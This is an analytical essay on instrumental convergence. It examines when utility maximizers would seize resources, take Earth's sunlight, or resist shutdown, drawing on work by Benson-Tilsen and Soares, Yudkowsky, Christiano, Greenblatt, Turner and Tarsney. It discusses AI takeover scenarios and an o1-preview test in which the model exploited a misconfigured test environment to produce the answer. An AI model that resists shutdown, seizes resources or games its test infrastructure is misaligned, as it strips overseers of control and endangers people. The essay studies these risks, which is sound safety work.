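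It also matters that the resources in Soares's example are spare. The broom gives up nothing by using idle pails and may run no risk, so it needs only a small reason to use them.

### Deadlines

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by optimizing a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible clearly fails this test. Filling the cauldron fails less obviously, because the cauldron takes up very little space, but the utility function sets no limit on the broom's time or effort. The same is true of the earlier Arbital example in which a superintelligence wants to keep a button pressed.

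Gallow gives an example in which time does limit the agent. Sia, a superintelligence, wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for her to improve her own mind, invent technology, hoard resources or use your atoms for something else, because that "would only keep you waiting longer for your milk."

This is convincing until Sia delivers the milk. Afterward, she might turn the earth into computers to check that she had delivered it. If she had left it at the wrong door, she could still bring another quart. "As soon as possible" favors speed but sets no deadline, so late milk is presumably better than none.

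Still, Gallow's point also applies to part of the period after the delivery. If the milk went to the wrong door, you are still waiting for it, and the quickest remedy is for Sia to walk back and look. Converting the earth would take far longer. Because she is in a hurry, she would prefer small, quick checks as long as any remained, and could prefer a grand project only after they ran out.

If a goal has a fixed time limit, such as delivering the milk within the next ten minutes, the gain from checking is zero once the time is up. Checking was useful only because Sia could repair a failure, and nothing she does after the deadline can make the delivery punctual. The same is true of an order for a million paperclips by midnight.

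A determined defender of Bostrom could reply that Sia can't be certain about the time, either. Let *c* be the probability that her clock is fast and the deadline has not yet passed, *g* the gain that a check would bring if there were still time, and *r* the loss it would risk. If the deadline has passed, the check makes no difference to her score, so

$$\text{margin} = c\,(g - r)$$

A small *c* shrinks the margin but doesn't change its sign, and the argmax rule depends only on the sign. With the paperclip figures, *r* is greater than *g*, so the agent stops either way. But if checking was worthwhile before the deadline, a strict maximizer with no other goals would continue afterward, because there is a small chance that its clock is wrong.

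The deadline works better against large projects. Taking over the planet to run checks might need a year to produce a result, so it could help only if the clock were a year fast. It is far more likely that the clock is an hour fast, and then the trouble caused in the first hour could ruin the result. The risk therefore far outweighs the gain. A deadline also leaves little time to build anything before it passes, although it doesn't limit effort during that time. With ten minutes to deliver the milk, Sia might push other shoppers out of the way.

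*Superintelligence 12* makes a similar point about short time horizons and goals that are easy to fulfill, both of which make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable than working directly on the goal. The notes also mention risk-averse preferences, but these would make no difference in the paperclip example. Risk aversion affects how a utility function values middling outcomes relative to good and bad ones, and an agent that recognizes only success and failure has no middling outcomes.

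### Other goals and repeated ones

People stop checking that they locked the front door mainly because they have other things to do, and a maximizer can stop checking for the same reason. Suppose the paperclip agent also has an order for a million staples, worth another 1 in utility if it finishes by Friday, and that an hour of recounting paperclips would reduce its chance of finishing by one in 10,000. The recount would gain 0.0000009 in expected utility and lose 0.0001, so the agent works on the staples instead.

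That works only while the second order is unfinished. Once both orders appear complete, the agent has two things to check and nothing else to do. A more reliable restraint is a goal that is never finished and conflicts with the means of checking, such as preserving the wildlife on the land where the computers would go. If losing the wildlife reduced the agent's expected utility by even one part in 100,000, that would outweigh all its doubt about the paperclips.

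A yearly order can have a similar effect. Suppose the agent must make exactly a million paperclips this year and in each of the next 20 years, and each success is worth 1. Suppose also that one way of checking this year's batch has a one in ten million chance of destroying both the batch and the factory permanently. With only this year's order, the agent would check, because the expected gain is 0.0000009 and the expected loss is 0.0000001. With all 21 orders, the expected gain is the same but the expected loss is 21 times as large, or 0.0000021, so the agent doesn't check.

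But if the check involves building equipment that will last, the gain recurs every year too, which makes checking more attractive again. A repeated goal also gives the agent more to lose from being switched off. If it is switched off after this year's batch, it loses up to 20 successes, which puts it in much the same position as the chess robot with a thousand games to play. An agent with a single order loses almost nothing if it is switched off after finishing. A repeated goal meant to discourage reckless checking may therefore give the agent a much stronger motive to resist shutdown.

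Designers could instead have the agent stop once success is probable enough, say 95%. This means giving up the argmax rule or changing what the agent maximizes, and Bostrom doubts that it would be safe.

### Telling a gain of one in a million from nothing

So far the agent has known its probabilities to seven decimal places, but in practice it would have to estimate them. To measure the reliability of its counting by trial runs, it would need about three million runs without a mistake before it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a million. It can't make even one trial run of seizing a data center, so it would have to estimate that risk from its general understanding of people and machines. If that estimate could be wrong by as little as one in 10,000, the possible error is over a hundred times the gain from checking.

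Errors of this size don't necessarily make the agent stop. Suppose that it considers a thousand ways of checking, each with the true margin of −0.0000091 shown in the table, and that its estimates of these margins have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.00001. About 180 of the plans will look better than stopping, and the best-looking one will typically appear ahead by about 0.00002. The agent follows the argmax rule, picks that plan and makes its success less likely. An agent that knew how noisy its estimates were would lower the highest ones, and if it lowered them enough, it would stop.

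A limited search can also make the agent miss a real gain. Soares writes the broom's choice rule as "sorta-argmax" because the broom may not have time to evaluate every action and takes the best it can find. He adds that accurate prediction and smart search are "basically the whole problem of AI". A broom with a good but imperfect search might well think of fetching another pail but miss a cleverer action that would add one millionth to its score.

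Predicting the agent's choice is harder than making it, because the agent acts on its own estimates. Even an observer who knew the true risk of seizing the data center would need to know the agent's estimate of that risk, to six or seven decimal places, and whether the agent had thought of the plan at all.

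## Whether a maximizer would leave Earth its sunlight

The broom floods the workshop because its utility function gives a flood no weight, and a superintelligence could be just as indifferent to what happens on Earth. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) concludes from a mathematical model that an agent would take resources from a region it doesn't care about "whenever doing so yields net resources." The paper uses the model to test an argument often made by people who are less worried, that a machine with no interest in us would not need the little we have because space is full of matter and energy.

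### The theorem

The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state. The agent also divides a stock of resources among the regions, and its available actions in a region depend on the resources it sends there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. A resource can be energy, matter or a technology, such as the spacecraft an agent needs to act in a distant region.

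A strategy is a complete plan of actions and allocations, and it is feasible if the agent will have the resources for each step when the time comes. Only the final state of the universe counts, and its utility is the sum of the regions' utilities:

$$U(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i)$$

The agent chooses a feasible strategy with the highest total utility. The model is deterministic, so expected utility equals utility. The agent is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ is the same for every state of that region.

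The theorem also uses the idea of a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region in which every step returns at least the resources the agent put in, and at least one step produces something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to build them. A strict reading of their definition excludes a project that returns less than it uses in its first few steps, so it covers solar panels only if building them and generating that energy count as one step.

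Now take a region *h* to which the agent is indifferent, and let *u* be the highest utility it can get from all the other regions without using anything from *h*. Every optimal strategy takes new resources from *h* if there are a cheap lunch in *h* and a plan for the other regions that meet three conditions:

1. The cheap lunch needs only resources that the other plan leaves free at the time.
2. The new resources from *h* cover whatever extra the other plan needs.
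3. The other plan achieves a utility greater than *u*.

To prove this, we compare the total utility of two strategies. The first two conditions ensure that the agent can carry out both plans together. Because the agent is indifferent to *h*, that region adds the same constant *C* to the total whatever happens there, so the combined plan is worth more than *u* + *C*. A strategy that takes nothing new from *h* can use only the agent's existing resources in the other regions, so it is worth at most *u* + *C* and can't be optimal. The proof works however slightly the plan for the other regions exceeds *u*.

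Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the mathematics is easy and that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Writing down the conditions is still useful, because people who expect a superintelligence to leave us alone have to say which condition would fail.

### One extra lamp

Suppose region A contains five unlit lamps, and an agent gets 1 utility for each lamp that is lit at the end. Lighting a lamp uses one unit of energy, and the agent has three units. Region B is a meadow to which the agent is indifferent. It can use all three units to run a digger that destroys the meadow and returns some energy.

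| | Energy the digger returns | Lamps in A | Utility if it spares the meadow | Utility if it digs | What the maximizer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net yield of one unit | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | Digs |
| No net yield | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | Either (a tie) |
| Extra unit has no use | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Either (a tie) |
| Net loss of one unit | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Spares the meadow |

In the first case, the agent destroys the meadow to light one more lamp. In the third, it could take the extra unit but would have no use for it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a weaker theorem for that situation, in which at least one optimal strategy takes the resources, though others may not. The model also ignores how long the digging takes. Only the final state counts, so a delay makes no difference unless the agent runs out of steps.

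The main theorem proves less than the paper's description of stripping a region might suggest. An agent counts as taking new resources from a region even if it only picks up one useful pebble there or buys grain from the people who live there. To conclude that it would take everything, we also need to know that it always has a use for more.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares supply that assumption in a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of positions, and each position holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently leaves an X in its place. It can also spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by region. If region *h* has zero weight and the other regions start with at least as many 0s as *h* has positions, the agent will burn everything in *h* except perhaps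 one position.

Giving *h* a positive weight doesn't preserve it either. The agent then turns some of the positions in *h* into 1s and burns nearly all the rest. If the people living there valued their 0s, they would lose them in both cases.

Richer sources elsewhere don't protect the region, because the agent can use those as well. In the earlier server example, renting made buying pointless because the system had only one task. But an agent with a use for all the energy it can get will harvest sunlight in the asteroid belt and then on Earth too, provided that harvesting Earth yields more resources than it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it would. They estimate that a square meter of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds around 10⁸ joules in living matter.

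### Seventy-seven dollars

Eliezer Yudkowsky put the same argument in terms of money in a 2024 post, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines superintelligences building a Dyson shell, which would surround the Sun and collect all its light. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so a builder that left a gap for us would lose that fraction of the light. The same fraction of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77.18, and Yudkowsky observes that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he is that rich.

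Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", but Yudkowsky attributes such a purchase almost entirely to his wanting the cookie and very little to his fortune. An agent that wants nothing from Earth loses slightly by leaving the gap that lets sunlight reach it. Utility has no absolute scale, so calling the loss tiny doesn't change which option ranks higher.

Several people who commented on the post thought Arnault was a poor example. He has given about $100 million to charity, by one commenter's estimate, which is more than a million gifts of $77. Another pointed out that he can't be equally generous to everyone, since sending $77 to each person alive would cost over $600 billion, whereas a superintelligence has only one Earth to spare. A third replied that humans would be one possible good cause among a huge number, with no special claim on its resources. But humans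 built the AI and already exist, which might make us stand out. Whether an AI would leave Earth its sunlight depends on its goals, so the size of Arnault's fortune can't settle the question.

The argument also assumes that the agent has a use for the last bit of sunlight, as the theorem's third condition requires. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and gives several reasons for the assumption. He argues that companies will keep building more capable systems, because an AI content with a solar panel in the woods would be a commercial failure. He also argues that if training produces a utility function with a hundred parts, at least one probably covers enough of the world that the agent can always do a little better by using a little more energy.

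He also cites a security test of OpenAI's o1-preview model. The program the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfiguration in the test infrastructure, used it to start a new copy of the program and had that copy print the answer. This is decent evidence of persistence, but the model turned a certain failure into a success, so we can't infer that a system would go to any trouble for a gain of one part in two billion.

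### The threshold for sparing us

The argmax rule would also make an agent with a small concern for humans give up a smaller amount of sunlight. Suppose it has *R* units of resources, each worth *v* to its main goal. Leaving Earth its sunlight costs *e* units, and the agent values humanity's survival for its own sake at *w*. Taking everything is worth *vR*, and sparing us is worth *v*(*R* − *e*) + *w*. The agent spares us if

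$$w > v\,e$$

The choice does not depend on *R*. An agent with a hundred billion stars chooses the same way as an agent with one, so the size of the universe gives neither a reason to leave us alone. The agent saves us only if it values our survival at more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 2.2 billion, of the value of everything it could do with the Sun's output.

The result depends on every unit of resources adding the same utility. If utility rises with the square root of resources, an agent with *R* units loses about *e*/(2√*R*) utility by giving up *e* of them. An agent with a hundred Suns therefore needs only a tenth as much concern for us as an agent with one to make the same sacrifice. The size of the universe helps us in that case, but only if the agent has some concern for us to begin with.

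Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent that cares a little about our region will still take its resources if they are useful enough elsewhere. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of the region by the agent's standards. If the region's resources would raise utility elsewhere by more than Δ, every optimal strategy takes them. In the lamp example, an agent that values the intact meadow at 0.5 still digs for the extra lamp, but one that values it at 2 doesn't. If the gain is smaller than Δ, the agent's choice depends on how much it values the particular states it is choosing between.

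Jessica Taylor's *On Eating the Sun* (2025) treats the Sun's mass, rather than only its light, as the resource, because the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with the energy in its matter. An agent that wanted to take the Sun apart would give up far more by leaving it shining than the sliver of sunlight in Yudkowsky's example. It could light Earth by some other means, but that would be a more deliberate kindness than leaving a gap for sunlight to reach us.

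Keeping people alive without preserving the rest of the planet would take much less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would support everyone. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

These options also have a drawback for us, because a maximizer that wants humans to survive will look for the one that uses the fewest resources. If living in a shelter counts as survival by its standards, it has no reason to keep the oceans as well. The threshold for saving Earth therefore applies only to an agent that specifically wants people to go on living there.

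### Christiano and Soares on caring a little

Nate Soares, who had worked on the theorem, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no concern for humans at all would harvest both the Sun and the biosphere. In his view, harvesting the biosphere is worthwhile if it yields more energy than it takes, regardless of how much energy is available elsewhere. Using the biosphere for fuel could also speed up the AI's early work, including the launch of probes toward galaxies that will otherwise move out of reach.

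The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that killing humans would add between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion to an AI's resources. Most of that gain would come from not having to delay its industrial expansion to keep Earth livable, a delay he thought would be closer to a month than a year. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against humans would decide the matter, so he thought Soares should have discussed how likely such a preference was.

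Christiano thought it quite likely that an AI would leave Earth its sunlight. One trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods that most people don't believe in. He expected most minds to have fairly messy preferences, and he knew of no convincing account of AI psychology that would rule out a little concern for the civilization that built the AI. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought indifference was a less likely cause of those deaths than war between AI systems, violence during the takeover, or a preference that conflicts with our survival.

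Soares replied that he had meant only to give the basic argument about an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but expected it to build an improved replica instead of keeping us. Similarly, people who preserve a wilderness might alter it to their own taste, for example by removing the suffering of wild animals. He had also argued in the post that making an AI care about us even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

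The two men agree about the choice rule. Both accept that an AI with no concern for us and something to gain would take what we have, and that an AI with enough of the right kind of concern wouldn't. They disagree about how likely training is to produce that concern by accident. The theorem doesn't bear on this, because it takes the utility function as given.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he calls low-effort and speculative, estimates the probabilities of various outcomes. Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and lose it well under one billionth of the resources it would eventually reach. He puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep us alive at about 85%, and the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20%. Allowing for the other ways a takeover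 might kill people, he estimates a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs take over, and an expected death toll of about half of all people.

Greenblatt first wrote the notes to explain why he expected many more deaths than someone else did, but he considers them relevant to the discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book also addresses the argument from the size of the universe, and its *Resources for Chapter 5* answers the question "It's a big universe. Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?"

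A commenter on Greenblatt's notes found a gap in the reasoning. Even if sparing Earth means giving up only a billionth of the reachable universe, that might be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. An agent could care slightly about us and still prefer the galaxy. The commenter compared this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples.

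This matters a good deal for a strict maximizer, because delay has a different kind of cost from a gap in a shell. The gap uses up a fixed amount of sunlight. A delay loses a fixed fraction of everything the agent will ever reach. If that fraction is *d* and every unit is worth *v*, the agent spares us only if

$$w > v\,d\,R$$

and here *R* doesn't cancel. For such an agent a larger universe makes us *more* expensive to save, which is the reverse of what people hoped for when they pointed out how big it is.

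Greenblatt replies that by a small motive he means being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources, however large the total. He thinks this is a natural way to care, and notes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter thinks this way of caring is natural for humans but a poor fit for systems trained by reinforcement learning. A maximizer could care in this way, but only if its utility function valued our survival more as its wealth grew, or valued each additional galaxy less than the last.

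Greenblatt also worries that an AI might care about us slightly but never act on it, since people and organizations are very bad at attending to their smallest priorities. A strict maximizer would be safer than a sloppy one in this respect, because it would act on its concern for us even if that concern only just outweighed the value of the sunlight. For the same reason, it would take even a sliver of sunlight if its concern fell just short.

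### Could we buy it?

Even if the agent doesn't care about us, we might offer it something in return for sunlight. Economists have known for two centuries that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country makes both hotdogs and buns faster than another. By trading, the first country cuts the work needed to feed its people from 26 hours to 25, and the second from 50 to 45.

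But this assumes that both countries go on existing. When cars replaced horses, a horse's labor was not always worth the hay it ate. For trade to save us, we would have to turn our sunlight into something the superintelligence values more than whatever it could make from the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if we could.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a similar result in their model, where agents trade as long as trade brings in more resources than force does. They think it reasonable to expect cooperation from a machine that is not much stronger than humanity as a whole. A machine that we could not stop from rearranging our region would do so if that yielded more resources than trade.

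Matthew Barnett, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, objects that people who expect the machine to use force rarely consider what it would lose by doing so. Humans would fight very hard against being taken apart for their atoms, and Barnett asks whether the atoms would be worth the fight. Another commenter answers that Yudkowsky expects an AI to develop technology that lets it dismantle us with fewer resources than trading with us would take, at a time when no rival AI of similar strength cares about humans. That may be true, but it is a prediction about technology and competition that doesn't follow from the choice rule.

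Greenblatt suggests that an AI might keep us alive because aliens it meets later could reward it for doing so. He also considers acausal trade, in which two agents that never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. In a later comment he gives about a 75% chance that such trades would make it worthwhile for an AI to use a ten-billionth of its resources on us, provided that the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. A commenter replies that many trading partners might be just as happy with stored copies of our minds, which the AI could keep with far fewer resources and offer to a wider range of partners.

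### What it costs to take a planet

The theorem assumes that region *h* contains a cheap lunch, and whether it does depends on the agent's abilities as well as the region. A meadow that yields one net unit when nobody defends it may yield nothing if its owners sabotage the digger. "Sufficiently powerful" here means able to take the resource while using and risking less than it yields. An agent without that ability would leave the region alone even if it followed the argmax rule perfectly and cared nothing for the people living there.

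We can add this to the threshold. Let *y* be the value of what the agent would take from us, *t* what it would lose in trade by taking it, and *k* the cost and risk of taking it minus the cost and risk of leaving us where we are. The agent spares us if

$$w + t > y - k$$

The table gives example cases with no trade. Values are in ten-billionths of everything the agent could achieve, and the sunlight is worth 4.5 in every case.

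| Concern for us (*w*) | Net cost and risk of taking (*k*) | Concern needed (*y* − *k*) | What the maximizer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | Takes the sunlight |
| 5 | 0 | 4.5 | Spares us |
| 0 | 6 | Less than zero | Spares us |
| 5 | −10 | 14.5 | Takes the sunlight |

In the third case the agent has no concern for us and still leaves us alone. It gives up only 6 by doing so. If a failed attack would lose the agent everything, an extra risk of six in ten billion would be enough to cancel the gain from attacking.

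In the last case, which is worse for us, *k* is negative because leaving us alone is riskier for the agent than removing us. Soares gives a reason to expect this: a civilization that has built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. If leaving us alone adds a one-in-a-billion chance that a rival ruins everything, removing that danger is worth more than twice as much to the agent as our sunlight.

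Christiano thinks this danger would be small for a very powerful AI. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to guard against humans and bring the risk of serious trouble well below one in a billion. The researcher Carl Shulman, who agreed with most of Christiano's comment, added that several superintelligent police per person would take only a small share of the AI's resources. Both estimates seem reasonable for an AI that has already won. But a risk well below one in a billion could still be about as large as the value of the sunlight, so we can't tell whether *k* would be positive or negative.

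During a takeover, an AI that is still confined to Earth may need our land, factories and power stations to get anywhere else, so what it could take from us is worth far more to it than the 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. Christiano thinks the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover is a conflict between powerful AI systems in which speed matters. If sparing us for a few days raised an AI's chance of losing everything to a rival by one percentage point, its expected loss would be about 22 million times the value of our sunlight. A concern for humans that would easily have saved us in peacetime would then make no difference.

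## When keeping options open is strictly better and when it is a tie

An agent that stays on can do many things later, and an agent that has been shut down can do nothing. Several researchers have tried to show from this difference alone that most agents would prefer to stay on, without assuming anything about what those agents want. Their arguments start from a simple fact about maximums. Let *S* be the set of plans open to an agent on one branch of a decision, and let *L* be a larger set that contains all of them and some others. Then

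$$\max_{a \in L} EU(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in S} EU(a)$$

A maximizer that gains options without giving anything up can still do anything it could have done before, so its expected utility never falls. It rises only if one of the extra plans has higher expected utility than every plan in *S*. Otherwise the highest expected utility is the same on both branches, and the argmax rule permits either. The choice then depends on a tie-breaking rule, such as tossing a coin or taking whichever option comes first on a list.

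Gallow points out that a longer menu of options takes more time to think through and can make other people resentful. If a maximizer would never use an added option, having it and not having it are tied, so even the smallest drawback makes the maximizer decline it. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent can bring about any of 99 outcomes and somebody offers it a hundredth, with every outcome equally likely to be its favorite. The new outcome is its favorite in one case out of 100, and the other 99 cases are ties. If the agent tosses a coin in a tie, it accepts the offer 50.5% of the time. If accepting has any drawback at all, it accepts at most 1% of the time.

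### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function lists the reward for every state, and an optimal policy is a way of moving among the states that collects as much reward as possible.

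The main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or switch itself off for good. Each room has an entrance that leads to two spots. The agent can settle in either spot in the right-hand room, but in only one in the left-hand room, where it has to step back if it visits the other. It can't return to the start from either room.

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take any one reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. Going right is optimal "for most reward functions" if, whichever reward function we start from, at least as many rearrangements make going right optimal but not going left as the reverse. Rearrangements that make both optimal, or neither, are not counted for either side.

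"At least as many" allows a tie, including one in which no rearrangement of the reward function favors either choice. The paper adds a further condition under which, for at least one starting reward function, strictly more rearrangements favor going right than favor the alternative.

Suppose one state has a reward of 1, the other seven have a reward of 0, and the agent maximizes its average reward in the long run.

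| Where the reward is | Number of states | Optimal choice at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | Switch off |
| A spot in the left-hand room | 2 | Go left |
| A spot in the right-hand room | 2 | Go right |
| The start or an entrance | 3 | Any (a tie) |

A single reward of 1 can be placed in any of eight states. Staying on is strictly better than switching off for four of these placements, worse for one, and tied for three. Going right is better than going left for two placements and worse for two. If we add a reward of 0.8 in a second state, there are 56 possible arrangements, and going right is better in 22 and worse in 17. The difference comes from arrangements where the reward of 1 is in the left-hand state that the agent can't stay in. Moving back and forth earns the agent an average of only 0.5, so it does better to go right and stay in the state with the 0.8 reward.

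Other reward functions produce far more ties. Suppose every state has a reward of 1 except for one state with 0. Staying on is now strictly better in one case out of eight, switching off is better in none, and the other seven are ties. The theorem still holds because staying on is better in more cases than switching off is. But in the seven ties the agent gains nothing by staying on, so whether it resists shutdown depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

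### What the discount rate does

An agent with discount rate γ counts a reward *t* steps away at γ*ᵗ* of its full value. When γ is 0, only the next state matters. Going left, going right and switching off each lead to a single next state, so if the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each choice is equally likely to be best, no matter how many options it leaves open afterward.

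When γ is 1, the long-run average reward matters most, and rewards along the way don't count. Turner and colleagues prove their shutdown result for agents that maximize this average. Such agents tend not to end up in any one resting state if they could reach others. An agent can leave most resting states, but it can't leave the off state, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering it. By the same reasoning, most reward functions favor staying alive in the video game Pac-Man, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own scoring.

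For γ between 0 and 1, the paper proves that going right is optimal at least as often as going left, because the right-hand room contains a relabeled copy of everything in the left-hand one. Thorstad summarizes the same theorem as ranking going left above shutting down at every discount rate. But neither room contains a copy of the off state in the required sense, because the agent must spend a step in the entrance before it can settle anywhere.

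That step can matter. Suppose again that the reward function has a single 0, and that γ is between 0 and 1. If the 0 is in the left-hand entrance or in the one spot where the agent can settle, switching off is better than going left. Going left is better only if the 0 is in the off state. Switching off is therefore better in two cases and going left in one, although going left keeps more options open.

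Turner and colleagues also define a state's power, which is roughly how well an agent could do from that state on average across reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the off state has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. A spot in the right-hand room has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. A choice that leads to more power can still be optimal less often. In the paper's example, one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time. It is much better under a few reward functions but worse under most.

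An option also helps only if the agent can find it. In another of the paper's examples, a state has two exits hidden among 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. An optimal agent would use them, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find them, and would have more real choice in a state with fewer exits. The paper cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal and that its results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

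### Random agents that toss a coin

Tarsney uses a more general model, which doesn't assume that an agent collects rewards along the way. His agent moves through a decision tree to a final outcome, and only that outcome has utility. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome, and a branch gives the agent more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

He then asks how a "random agent" would choose, meaning an expected-utility maximizer whose utility function is drawn from a probability distribution. The distribution favors no outcome over any other, rules out no type of utility function, and has zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent to everything. When two options tie, the random agent picks one at random.

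His Proposition 1 concerns a branch that offers every lottery available on another branch and at least one more. A random agent is more likely than not, but not certain, to choose the larger branch. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C. An AI system that stays fully on can bring about any of them, a restricted mode would let it choose between A and B, and shutdown would lead to A. If we assume no two outcomes have exactly the same utility, the chances are as follows.

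| Alternative to staying fully on | Fully on is strictly better | Tie | Stays fully on if it tosses a coin in a tie | Stays fully on if ties go to the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown (A only) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| Restricted mode (A or B) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The restricted mode is as good as full operation for any agent whose favorite outcome is A or B. A random agent stays fully on two-thirds of the time, but in half of those cases only because a coin flip broke a tie. If it always broke ties in favor of the restricted mode, it would choose that mode two-thirds of the time. Proposition 1 therefore depends on the tie-breaking rule as well as the argmax rule.

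This suggests making the agent break every tie in favor of shutdown as a simple safety measure. Designers have also tried to create ties on purpose by adjusting the utilities. But a tie-breaking rule has no effect on agents that strictly prefer B or C, as two-thirds of the agents facing shutdown in this example do.

### When every agent gains

Tarsney's Proposition 2 proves that a random agent chooses the larger branch with probability one, so that ties have probability zero, if every lottery on the smaller branch lies in the interior of the set of lotteries on the larger one. The larger branch then lets the agent improve on any of those lotteries in whichever direction it prefers.

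With three outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are A, B and C. Suppose shutdown would leave a 40% chance of A and a 30% chance each of B and C, while staying on would let the agent move up to one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other. The lotteries it could then reach form a small hexagon with the shutdown lottery at its center. Whatever its preferences, the agent can move one percentage point from its worst outcome to its best. If those outcomes have utilities 0 and 1, this raises its expected utility by 0.01. It would still gain if it could move only a billionth of a percentage point.

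Every such agent will also run a small risk to stay on. Let *E* be the expected utility of shutdown and *p* the chance that resisting leads straight to the agent's worst outcome. The agent resists if

$$(1-p)(E + 0.01) > E$$

Since *E* + 0.01 can't be more than 1, this holds for any *p* below 1%, whatever the agent's goal. But an agent whose favorite outcome is A would accept no risk to avoid a shutdown that is certain to lead to A.

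Proposition 2 has the argument's strongest conclusion, but its condition is hard to meet. A guaranteed outcome is a corner of the triangle, and a corner can't have other options on every side. Shutdown must therefore leave every outcome some chance, and staying on must let the agent raise the probability of any of them. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might make this possible, though he says it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that they help with every possible end.

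Applying either proposition to survival also requires the idealization that the agent could stay on, do nothing, and get exactly the lottery that shutdown would have given it. If staying on uses electricity or alarms the operators, the agent can no longer get that lottery. Tarsney accepts that most real choices close off some possibilities while keeping others open, so his two relations will rarely rank them.

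### Choices that power cannot rank

A branch that offers more lotteries isn't always more likely to be chosen if it doesn't contain the other branch's lotteries. Tarsney considers a relation in which one branch counts as more powerful if it contains a relabeled copy of the other and something extra. Suppose going up gives A, B and C probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels A and B turns the lottery from going up into the first one from going down, so going down is more powerful in this sense. But an agent goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A. A random agent is equally likely to do either, and the extra lottery doesn't change the choice of any agent that would otherwise have gone up.

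He then proves that no complete ranking of branches, by power or anything else, could always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In the proof, one branch lets the agent veto an outcome, leaving the others equally likely, and the other lets it boost an outcome. With three outcomes, boosting gives the chosen one a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each.

| Agent's utilities | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost | What the maximizer does |
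|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 1 | 4/5 | Takes the veto |
| 1, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 1/2 | 3/5 | Takes the boost |

An agent that is happy with most outcomes prefers the veto, which protects it against the bad one, while an agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the boost, which makes that outcome more likely. Neither option is simply "more power". Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing which kind of agent the system is likely to be, and the argument from instrumental convergence was supposed to work without that information.

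### A good shot at near-absolute power

The problem of ranking branches matters less if one of them offers almost everything. Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximizer could do better, so every maximizer likes it at least as much as any other position, and most like it more. Real agents won't have absolute power, but expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

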